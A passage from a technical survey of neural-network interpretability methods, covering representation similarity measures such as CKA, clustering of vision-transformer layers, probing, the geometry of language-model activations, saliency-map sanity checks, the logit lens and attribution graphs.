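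Any two layers give tables of the same size, whatever their widths. Olah flattens each table into one long list and projects the lists with t-SNE, so each point in the plot is an entire representation. Geoffrey Hinton named this meta-SNE. Olah suggests using it during training to see whether a network is moving towards the representations of earlier successful networks or those of failed ones. Meta-SNE is still a projection, though of layers rather than examples, so the usual doubts about gaps and positions in t-SNE plots apply. It also treats two layers as different if the only change is that all the activations have doubled.

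Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of a picture. If $X$ and $Y$ are the tables of two layers for the same examples, with each column's average subtracted, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{T}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{T}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{T}Y \rVert_F}$$

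where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent recipe is to compute the dot product of every pair of examples in each layer and then take the cosine of the angle between the two resulting lists. Rotating a layer or multiplying it by a constant doesn't change the score. For two layers of one unit each, CKA is simply their squared correlation.

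Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten networks with the same ten-layer design but different random starting weights. Layer 4 of one network should resemble layer 4 of another more than it resembles that other network's layer 7. CKA identified the matching layer in 99.3% of cases, compared with about 15% at best for methods based on canonical correlation, the previous standard.

A high CKA score doesn't mean that two layers are equally useful. In the one-dimensional example with equal class sizes, the input and the hidden layer have a high CKA of about 0.84, although the classes are separable only in the hidden layer. CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, and the hidden layer's highest-variance direction still has the classes in the order B, A, B. In *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) found the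 same weakness in real networks. They could delete many low-variance components, enough to harm a probe's accuracy, before CKA fell much.

The score can also fall when nothing important has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) show that moving a few points far away, or shifting a group of points without affecting linear separability, can change CKA drastically. They also altered networks to obtain a chosen CKA value with almost no change in the networks' behaviour.

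Small samples also inflate CKA. If two layers of $d$ units contain only independent random numbers, their expected CKA on $N$ examples is roughly $d/(d+N)$, which is 0.91 for 2,048 units and 200 examples. Corrected versions of CKA remove most of this bias, and using many more examples than units also helps.

### Clusters in a vision transformer

*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, December 2025) also uses persistent homology to count separate pieces. It ignores loops and voids because the aim is to find out whether classes form separate clusters. The main example is a vision transformer with 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, which classifies CIFAR-10 images with 96% accuracy. Athreya and Rosen pass 200 test images through it, 20 from each class, and join images whose activations point in similar directions.

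Two scores compare the clusters $C_k$ with the classes $T_j$:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_j |C_k \cap T_j|, \qquad \text{homogeneity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max_k |T_j \cap C_k|$$

Purity falls if a cluster mixes classes, and homogeneity falls if a class is scattered over several clusters. Elsewhere, homogeneity often means something closer to purity. Suppose three cats and three dogs form the clusters {cat, cat}, {cat, dog} and {dog, dog}. Purity is 5/6, because the largest class in each cluster has two, one and two members, respectively. Homogeneity is 4/6, because the cluster with the most cats has two cats and the cluster with the most dogs has two dogs.

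| Layer | Clusters | Homogeneity | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 197 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 159 | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 52 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 11 | 33 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The values are averages over three samples of 200 images. At layer 9 most images are still alone or in tiny groups, while at layer 11 most of each class is in one cluster. Layer 0's perfect purity is meaningless because a cluster of one image can't mix classes.

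Athreya and Rosen use the class labels to choose the distance at which they read off the clusters. For each layer, they take the distance that maximises 0.7 times the purity plus 0.3 times the homogeneity. Leaving every image on its own scores $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.715$, while putting all the images in one cluster scores only $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37$, so a layer without class structure is split into fragments. With the two weights swapped, the scores would be 0.335 and 0.73, and the same layer would become one big cluster with perfect homogeneity and a purity of 0.1. Athreya and Rosen conclude that homogeneity, not purity, reveals where the classes form, but this conclusion depends on their weights. The contrast between layers 9 and 11 depends less on the weights, because at layer 11 a single distance gives high values for both measures.

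Using labels to choose the distance also shows each layer's best separation of the labelled classes and makes unexpected groups harder to find. On the house numbers of Rauber and colleagues, this procedure would tend to reject a distance that splits each digit into light and dark groups. For data without labels, Athreya and Rosen suggest choosing the distance by the largest gap in the sequence of mergers.

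They acknowledge that their clusters are essentially those of single-linkage clustering, a much older method that starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other. They add linked diagrams that display the mergers and the classes together. Single linkage is known for chaining, in which a few intermediate points connect two groups that are otherwise far apart.

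The number of clusters depends heavily on the sample. In a separate test, layer 11 had 23 clusters with 250 images and 464 with 2,000, although CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. Most of the extra clusters were very small, and when Athreya and Rosen removed the small ones from ten samples of 200 images, nine or ten remained in each. The layer therefore probably does form roughly one large cluster per class, but the count of 33 is specific to the sample.

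Athreya and Rosen also argue that their scores detect damage that accuracy does not show. Storing each of the network's weights in 8 bits lowered its accuracy from 96% to 94%, while homogeneity at layer 10 fell by 0.10 (from 0.71 to 0.61) and at layer 11 by only 0.05, to 0.80. But in the experiment above, the unmodified network scored 0.77 at layer 10, not 0.71. This difference of 0.06 between two measurements of the same network is more than half the drop they attribute to compression at that layer.

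### Information that later layers ignore

All these measurements describe what a layer contains, which may include information the network doesn't use. In the one-dimensional example, a probe on the two hidden units can tell with perfect accuracy whether a point of class B came from the left or the right. But the output depends only on $h_1 + h_2$, which is the same for both sides, so the probe succeeds even though the network doesn't use the difference between left and right to classify points.

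One reply is to test the probe itself, as *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) does for part-of-speech probes on language networks. Its control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

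They found that probes with a hidden layer were about as accurate on parts of speech as linear probes but much better at memorising random labels, so their high accuracy was weaker evidence about the network. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. In the language network ELMo, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second, but substantially less selective.

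Control tasks show whether a probe learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the representation, but not whether the network uses that information. The left–right probe above would pass any such test. To test whether the network uses the information, we have to remove it and see whether the output changes. In the small network, we can replace both $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their average. At $x = 0.8$ this turns $(0.998, 0)$ into $(0.499, 0.499)$, the same values we get at $x = -0.8$. No probe can now recover the side, but the sum is unchanged and so is every prediction.

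In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested whether the language network BERT relies on the properties that probes can find in its activations. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the direction it used from the activations, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the property. They then measured how well the network could still predict missing words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Removing information about parts of speech made the predictions considerably worse, while removing information about phrase boundaries had almost no effect, even though probes could detect those boundaries well above chance. Across the properties they tested, a probe's accuracy didn't predict how much the network relied on the property.

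Deleting a direction can also delete other information that shares it, and a property that linear probes can no longer find may survive in a form that later layers can decode. Deleting individual units is even riskier. Doimo found that in sufficiently wide image classifiers, the units of the last hidden layer form groups that carry the same information and differ only by noise. A large enough random subset of these units could still classify all the training images correctly. Someone could therefore delete many units from such a layer without affecting the output and wrongly conclude that the network never used what they encoded.

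## Whole-dataset views of language models

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, so the natural plot has one point per picture, coloured by class. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each text gives many points in every layer, one per token, and there are tens of thousands of possible next tokens. The analyst therefore has to decide what counts as an example and which of its properties to look for.

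### The residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds something to it. If $x_t^{(l)}$ is the list for token $t$ after $l$ layers, then

$$x_t^{(l+1)} = x_t^{(l)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m$ comes from a small multilayer perceptron, which processes each token separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

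The residual stream has the same width in every layer, for example 4,096 numbers in each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) points out that this makes comparisons between layers more reliable than in image networks, whose layers differ in width. As in a residual network for images, the same linear projection can be used for every layer, and each point's movement shows what the layer added.

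The vectors also get longer from layer to layer, as Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) found in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*. They used PCA and UMAP to plot activations of GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B on old books. (They name GPT-2 Large but list only 12 blocks, the number in the smallest GPT-2.) In a joint PCA of all layers, the long vectors of the late layers hid everything else. Rescaling every vector to length 1 made the layers form an orderly progression, but it also means that a point's movement no longer equals what the layer added.

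They also plotted the additions $a$ and $m$ separately. In the middle layers of both models, the attention outputs and the perceptron outputs occupied different regions every time they repeated the UMAP plots. In some of the LLaMa plots, a few stray points squeezed nearly all the others into a small area.

### Tokens, last tokens or averages

Suppose a dataset consists of four two-word reviews and a layer has two units. With these made-up activations, the choice of point decides what the plot shows:

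| Review | First token | Last token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| soup good | (0, 0) | (3, 2) | (1.5, 1) |
| soup bad | (0, 0) | (3, −2) | (1.5, −1) |
| film good | (8, 0) | (4, 2) | (6, 1) |
| film bad | (8, 0) | (4, −2) | (6, −1) |

The word "soup" has the same activations in both reviews because, in a model that predicts the next token, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it.

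When the last token represents each review, the nearest neighbour of "soup good" is "film good", at a distance of 1. The first principal component is unit 2, with 94% of the variance, so the plot separates the reviews by opinion. When the average of its tokens represents each review instead, the nearest neighbour is "soup bad". The first component is then unit 1, with 84% of the variance, and the plot separates the reviews by subject. Plotting all eight tokens also gives most of the variance to unit 1 (80%), and the four reviews' first tokens fall on two points.

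Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, use the last token because only it can contain information about the whole text. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, average over tokens, which makes it easy to compare sequences of different lengths. When they tested averaging on an image network, it lowered the estimated intrinsic dimension but left the shape of the curve across layers much the same.

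Some analysts also average over examples. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) analyses a language model that plays a game over several rounds. Each point in its PCA is the average of all games in which the model made the same choice in the same round under the same conditions, because a PCA of individual games would mix several sources of variation. The first four components of these averages explain 61% to 64% of their variance. Averaging hides the scatter of individual games, so the averages can separate cleanly even if the games overlap.

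### One token that dominates the plot

In many language models, a few tokens have extremely large values in a few units. Researchers call these values massive activations. According to *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), the vectors of these tokens are 10 to 100 times as long as any other token's, and the first token of every text is one of them.

A single such token can determine the first principal component of a PCA. Suppose 999 tokens have vectors of length 1, spread evenly over 100 directions, and one token has a vector of length 100. The long vector adds about $0.001 \times 100^2 = 10$ to the total variance, and the others together add about 1. The first principal component then points towards the long vector and accounts for 91% of the variance. If the long vector had length 10, the first component would account for only 10%.

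*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured this share in the middle layers of ten models on Wikipedia text. It ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A PCA plot that displays 99.9% of a layer's variance may therefore show almost nothing about the text.

Delisle and Tan were mainly interested in sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activations from a small number of learned directions. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

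Leaving out the first token often helps. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7%, probably because other tokens have massive activations too. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* reports that the related model Qwen3-8B has a second such token in some texts. In one collection of texts it was usually a digit, and in another it was the first content word after a short opening token. A rule for excluding tokens that works for one collection may therefore fail for another.

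Rescaling all vectors to length 1 limits the influence of any single token. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) includes two checks for Gemma 3 4B, correlating the first principal component with vector length and repeating the PCA on rescaled vectors.

The same problem can create a spurious pattern when each text is represented by the average of its token vectors. Massive activations can be largely independent of the input. Suppose the first token has nearly the same vector, with norm 1,000, in every text. It then contributes a vector of norm 50 to the average of a 20-token text and 25 to that of a 40-token text, so a PCA of the averages might mainly sort the texts by length.

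Massive activations can also make one layer look more important than it is. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they appear abruptly within one layer and then keep their direction. Ning and colleagues find that they shrink again in the last layers. A plot of all tokens across layers may therefore show a sudden change that involves only one token per text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that changing the normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors inside the network, can suppress massive activations.

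### Position in the text

A token's position in the text can also shape the picture. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. Ning and colleagues averaged GPT-2's activations over texts and middle layers to get one point per position, then plotted all 15 pairs of the first six principal components. Every pair showed a regular curve, part of a high-dimensional helix that other researchers had already described.

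LLaMa encodes position differently, by rotating vectors inside the attention step. Its early positions formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud, but this pattern disappeared in the later components. Ning and colleagues couldn't tell whether the pattern came from the rotation or from later tokens having more text before them.

Someone who plots all tokens of many texts could easily mistake such a curve for a feature of the texts' meaning. Taking every point from the same position avoids this. Cheng and colleagues used the last token of texts that were all 20 tokens long, which also kept the first token's massive activations out of the data.

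### Dimension across the layers

Cheng and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of every layer in five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters: OPT, Llama-3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. They took 50,000 short texts each from novels, Wikipedia and a mixed collection called the Pile. Their estimator uses the distances from each point to its $k$-th and $2k$-th nearest neighbours, with $k$ usually around 32, rather than the distances to its two nearest neighbours.

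The dimension was in the tens, far below the 4,096 units of each layer. In four of the models, it began rising towards a peak at about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the order of the tokens, the dimension stayed low throughout. Untrained models had no peak either. The peak therefore depends on both training and coherent text.

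To find out what changes at the peak, they compared each layer with the input. For each text, they took its nearest neighbour in layer $A$ and looked up that neighbour's rank $r^B$ in layer $B$:

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j\,:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}$$

This is close to 0 if texts have the same nearest neighbours in both layers and about 1 if the two layers are unrelated. With 10,000 texts, an average rank of 500 gives 0.1. Texts that were neighbours at the peak tended to be far apart in the input layer. Around the peak, probes also became worse at recovering sentence length, but their accuracy at detecting swapped words and nonsensical sentences was at or near its highest.

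Models with an earlier peak tended to predict text better (the rank correlation between the peak's starting layer and the average prediction error was 0.65). But the 15 data points come from only five models, and the peak starts at nearly the same layer in all three sources, so the evidence is weaker than 15 independent measurements would be. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found that a layer's intrinsic dimension corresponds closely to how well the layer predicts the brain activity of people processing language.

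Valeriani and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about where meaning appears. They mainly studied transformers for proteins and images. In the protein models, the dimension peaked at 20 to 32 in the first third of the layers and then fell to between 5 and 7. Related proteins were most often neighbours in these low-dimensional layers. In a preliminary analysis of text, they used the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 and found that sentences from film reviews were most likely to have neighbours with the same sentiment about 30% of the way through the model, where the dimension had its first minimum.

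Cheng and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come partly from the methods. They trained classifiers on last tokens, while Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and looked at neighbours. Both differences could matter, since switching from last tokens to averages changed every nearest neighbour in the four reviews, and probes and neighbourhoods gave different impressions of the ResNet image classifiers. Running both tests on last-token and averaged points from the same model would show how much each difference contributes.

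### The quality of middle layers

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested how useful each layer's activations were for 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts. In nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last one, by an average of between 2% and 16%. This held for transformers that predict the next token, for BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides, and for Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

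They also measured how widely the tokens of one text spread out within a layer. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of dot products between tokens, the entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

The entropy is high if the tokens use many directions equally and close to 0 if a single direction dominates. In Pythia, the entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues interpret this drop as compression, in which the network filters out unnecessary details, and attribute it to next-token training. In BERT, the entropy stayed high in all layers.

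*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) instead attributes the drop in entropy to the length of the first token's vector. It proves that when this vector is much longer than the others, one direction must dominate. It also shows that in six models the entropy falls at the same layers where the vector becomes very long.

In a text of 100 tokens whose vectors are perpendicular and all have length 1, the entropy is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. Making one vector 100 times as long reduces the entropy to about 0.1, although the other 99 haven't changed. Skean and colleagues found that the drop appears in the residual stream and much less in the outputs that attention and the perceptron add to it, which fits this explanation. Recomputing the entropy without the first token would show how much real compression remains.

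The better results from middle layers don't depend on this question, because they were measured on the tasks. BERT also did best at a middle layer, without a marked drop in entropy, so compression can't be the only reason middle layers do better.

### Clusters that appear suddenly or not at all

Some recent studies plot the last token at every layer to find out where a model computes something. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) disturbs a model's activations at one of ten places in the prompt. Each layer's PCA contains 1,000 disturbed points and one undisturbed point. In three model families, the disturbed points largely overlap in one layer and form ten separate clusters, one for each place, in the next.

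A clustering algorithm could already identify the places better than chance one layer before this seemingly sudden change, though far less accurately than after it. Some of the information was therefore present before it became visible.

*Fresh in memory* (2025) trained a model on one dataset and then on another, and tested whether its activations distinguish the newer material from the older. A linear probe could tell them apart, but the two groups overlapped completely in a PCA plot of layer 13 of 16. The first two components explained less than 7% and less than 6% of the variance, and the first ten together explained less than 30%. The distinction lay in a direction with little variance, which the PCA plot leaves out.

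*Representations in Motion* (2026) plots a PCA of one token per prompt at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for tasks such as lying when instructed to. Its conclusions do not rely on these plots, since it computes its similarity and rotation scores from the full activations.

### A curve that counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examines how a language model predicts where lines break in text of a fixed width. Because tokens vary in length, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee and colleagues described this count as a position on a curved shape in the space of activations, then tested the description by changing the activations.

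Such a test can show that a convincing picture is wrong. If the curve represents the character count, moving an activation from the point for 40 characters to the point for 70 should make the model end the line sooner. An equally large change in an unrelated direction should have much less effect.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tests how well a helix describes the curve in layer 5 of a language model. The helix accounted for 69% of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300. Looking only at the shorter range would therefore lead a reader to overestimate how far the description applies.

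The study then fine-tuned one version of the model directly on the line-breaking task and another to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix. The second version followed the helix better on the shorter range (93%, compared with 73% for the first) but did worse at the task, with line breaks off by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6.

Another experiment transferred the changes from the helix training into layer 5 of the model, a limited number of directions at a time. Even 1,024 directions recovered only about 68% of the improvement. A helix occupies only a few directions, so the training probably changed much more than the shape it was meant to improve.

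### The same direction in another corpus

A principal component or a single unit is a direction in a layer's space, and analysts often name it after the examples that lie farthest along it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that the name can depend on the corpus, the collection of texts the examples come from. They passed 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT and represented each sentence as a point, using the last layer's activations for a special marker that opens every input.

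In a corpus of questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In a corpus of novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list alone would have suggested a clear meaning for the unit. The annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit across the four corpora.

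Random directions looked just as meaningful as the units. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80% of the units and 82% of the random directions, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. This is because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction often come from the same small neighbourhood and resemble each other. The four corpora form separate clusters in a UMAP plot, and a linear classifier can separate them with high accuracy, so the neighbourhood at the far end of a direction differs from one corpus to another.

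Bolukbasi and colleagues also found directions with a more general meaning. They sorted the sentences of each corpus into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora. By chance, 1.7% of pairs would show a trend in a given corpus, and about one in 13 million would show one in all four. General directions therefore exist, but they are far less common than results from a single corpus suggest.

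Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, raised a related objection to simplified descriptions of a whole layer. In tests on strings of nested brackets and on computer code, they replaced a model's activations with simpler versions, for example by keeping only the main directions or by grouping similar activations into clusters. The simplified model behaved much like the original on data like those used to build the simplification, but matched it less well on other data. A projection or a set of clusters can therefore leave out information the network uses on unfamiliar inputs, even when it fits the original dataset well.

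Repeating an analysis on several corpora shows which findings hold more widely. Cheng and colleagues found that the peak in intrinsic dimension began at nearly the same layer for all three of their text sources but was lower for the novels. The starting layer is therefore more likely than the peak's height to be a property of the model. However, they chose all three sources to resemble the models' training data, so even the starting layer might change with less familiar text.

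## Views of one example at a time

A point's position in a plot of a hidden layer shows which other inputs have similar activations, but not which part of the input determined that position. Two photos of whales may lie side by side because of the whales or because of the sea around them. To find out, we have to examine what the network does with a single photo.

### Activations drawn as images

The most direct method is to display the activations. In a convolutional network, each filter, or channel, produces a grid of activations whose cells correspond to places in the input. Fleuret reproduces an example from Yosinski and colleagues (2015), who found a channel that responds to faces in a network trained on ImageNet, which has no class for faces. The channel's 13×13 grid activates where the photo contains the face of a person, a cat or a lion. Yosinski and colleagues' software also ran on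 live video, so viewers could move in front of a webcam and see whether the response followed them.

The grid shows where in the image the channel responded, which a cloud of points leaves out. But a layer can have hundreds of channels, so Fleuret picks a few at random, and most of them have no obvious meaning on their own. The display also doesn't show whether a response affected the network's answer.

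### Gradients and integrated gradients

A saliency map gives every pixel a score for its effect on the output. If $S(x)$ is the network's score for a class, the simplest map is the gradient:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

The gradient shows which pixels would change the score most if they changed slightly. It can mislead where the output is nearly flat, as in the one-dimensional example at $x = 0.8$, where the gradient is only 0.05.

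Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with such flat regions. It picks a baseline $b$, often an all-black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\,b + t(x - b)}\, dt$$

The scores of all pixels add up to $S(x) - S(b)$, so with a single input the method returns that difference. For $x = 0.8$ and a baseline of 0, the score is 0.997, because the path crosses the steep part of $S$ at 0.5. Multiplying the gradient by the input takes less computation but gives 0.04.

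The baseline strongly affects the result. With a baseline of −0.8, which also belongs to class B, the score for $x = 0.8$ is 0. Both answers are correct, but for different comparisons. A black baseline also gives every black pixel a score of zero, because $x_i - b_i$ is zero there, so the map can never highlight the empty space on the left of a handwritten 3 that distinguishes it from an 8.

SmoothGrad instead averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, the average gradient at $x = 0.8$ is about 0.7, since some copies land near the boundary. Grad-CAM works at the coarser resolution of the last convolutional layer. It weights each of that layer's channels by its average gradient, adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive part.

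### Maps that survive random weights

A saliency map that outlines a bird may reveal little about the network, because an edge detector also outlines the bird without using any network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, working back from the output layer, and compares the map at each stage with the original. The second compares maps from a normally trained network with maps from one that has memorised shuffled labels. A map that hardly changes in these tests can't explain what the network learned.

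"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned by replacing its trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. The tests used an Inception v3 network for ImageNet and smaller networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU, gave almost the same map however many layers were random, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM.

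With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird stayed visible after many layers had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But with the signs included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. To see why, suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8, and two unrelated networks have the gradients $(1, -2, 1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1, -2, 2)$. Multiplying the gradients by the pixel values gives $(0, 0, 0.9, -0.8)$ and $(0, 0, -1.8, 1.6)$. Both maps highlight the same two pixels, because the others are black, but the signs are opposite.

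The test has its own problems, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The structural similarity index, one of the measures for comparing maps $A$ and $B$, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps and $C_2$ is a small constant. A method that outputs fresh random noise each time has a covariance near zero, so it gets an excellent score for sensitivity while explaining nothing. Gradients in ReLU networks are rather noisy, which may be part of the reason they pass.

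Binder and colleagues' second objection is that a correct map should sometimes stay the same after weights are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random weights above them can't make the output depend on it, and a faithful map leaves the lake blank before and after. When they randomised a layer in a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores, because the block's identity path still carried the signal. They also covered parts of images with blurred patches and measured how the output changed. By this measure, guided backpropagation predicted the important regions better than the gradient or integrated gradients did.

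This second objection is weaker when every layer is random, since no trained lower layers remain to preserve the pattern. But the result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed.

Researchers still use the test, but many now treat it as one check among several. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes passing it as necessary but not sufficient. Because of Binder and colleagues' objections, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary diagnostic, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out structural similarity. Developers also apply the test to new methods, such as the transformer in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which is designed to show how much each image patch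 contributes.

One recent result shows how much depends on the stage at which the maps are compared. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a crop-disease classifier on 40 images of apple leaves, using the average rank correlation with the original map:

| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Output classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| and the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| and the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
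| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because low-level structure in the image determines much of its map. The first two rows are weak evidence for this, because most of the trained network is still intact in them. When the whole network is randomised, SmoothGrad is only slightly worse than Grad-CAM.

The measure of similarity can also hide a large change. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.96 after full randomisation, but the most important tenths of the image before and after overlapped by only 11%, about the overlap expected by chance. Smooth maps with only positive values always point in roughly the same direction. For example, $(1, 1.1, 0.9, 1)$ and $(1.1, 0.9, 1, 1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although their largest values are in different places.

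Methods that do well in such tests may still disagree. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examined networks that plan delivery routes. Changing the stop ranked most important by the gradient reversed the network's next decision in about half of all steps, and two other methods, one of them integrated gradients, did almost exactly as well. Yet the three methods highlighted different kinds of input, so an analyst's conclusions would have depended on which one they used.

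### The logit lens

Saliency maps connect the output directly to the input and skip the layers in between. In a transformer, the residual stream offers a way to look at those layers, because every layer adds to the same list of numbers. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens in 2020. It applies the model's own output step to an intermediate layer:

$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x^{(l)})\big)$$

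Here $x^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at the last token after $l$ layers, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

This example uses a made-up model with three units and a two-word vocabulary, and leaves out the rescaling. The row of $W_U$ for "Texas" is $(2, 0, 0)$ and the one for "Austin" is $(0, 2, 0)$. The prompt is a request for the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

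| Layer | Activations | "Texas" | "Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 0, 0) | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | (2, 1.5, 0) | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | (2, 3.5, 0) | 5% | 95% |

The lens shows which word the model ranks highest for this prompt, and unlike a probe, it needs no training or labels. A plot of many prompts at each layer wouldn't show that word, though it might show when the Texan prompts form a cluster.

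The logit lens can miss information that the model stores in a different form from the last layer's. If the activations at layer 2 were $(2, 0, 3.5)$, and layer 3 moved the 3.5 from the third unit to the second, the lens would show 98% for "Texas" at layer 2, even though layer 2 already contained the answer. Belrose and colleagues (2023) reduce this problem with the tuned lens, which uses a trained linear translation from each layer into the coordinates of the last.

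### Tracing one prompt

The logit lens shows that the prediction changed at a layer, but not what changed it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents attribution graphs, an attempt to show the steps that lead to a prediction. Single units in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so the first step is to train a second network to imitate the model's multilayer perceptrons. This network's units, called features, are rarely active and often have a recognisable meaning. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features.

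For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then fix the attention patterns and the rescaling steps at the values they had on that prompt. They also add error nodes, which make up for whatever the imitation gets wrong. With these parts fixed, the effect of an active feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is simply

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all direct routes from $s$ to $t$. If a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and weight 0.5, and a "say a capital" feature has activation 3 and weight 1, they add 2 and 3 to the input of a "say Austin" feature. The complete graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Removing the least influential parts typically cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour, and the researchers then group related features by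 hand.

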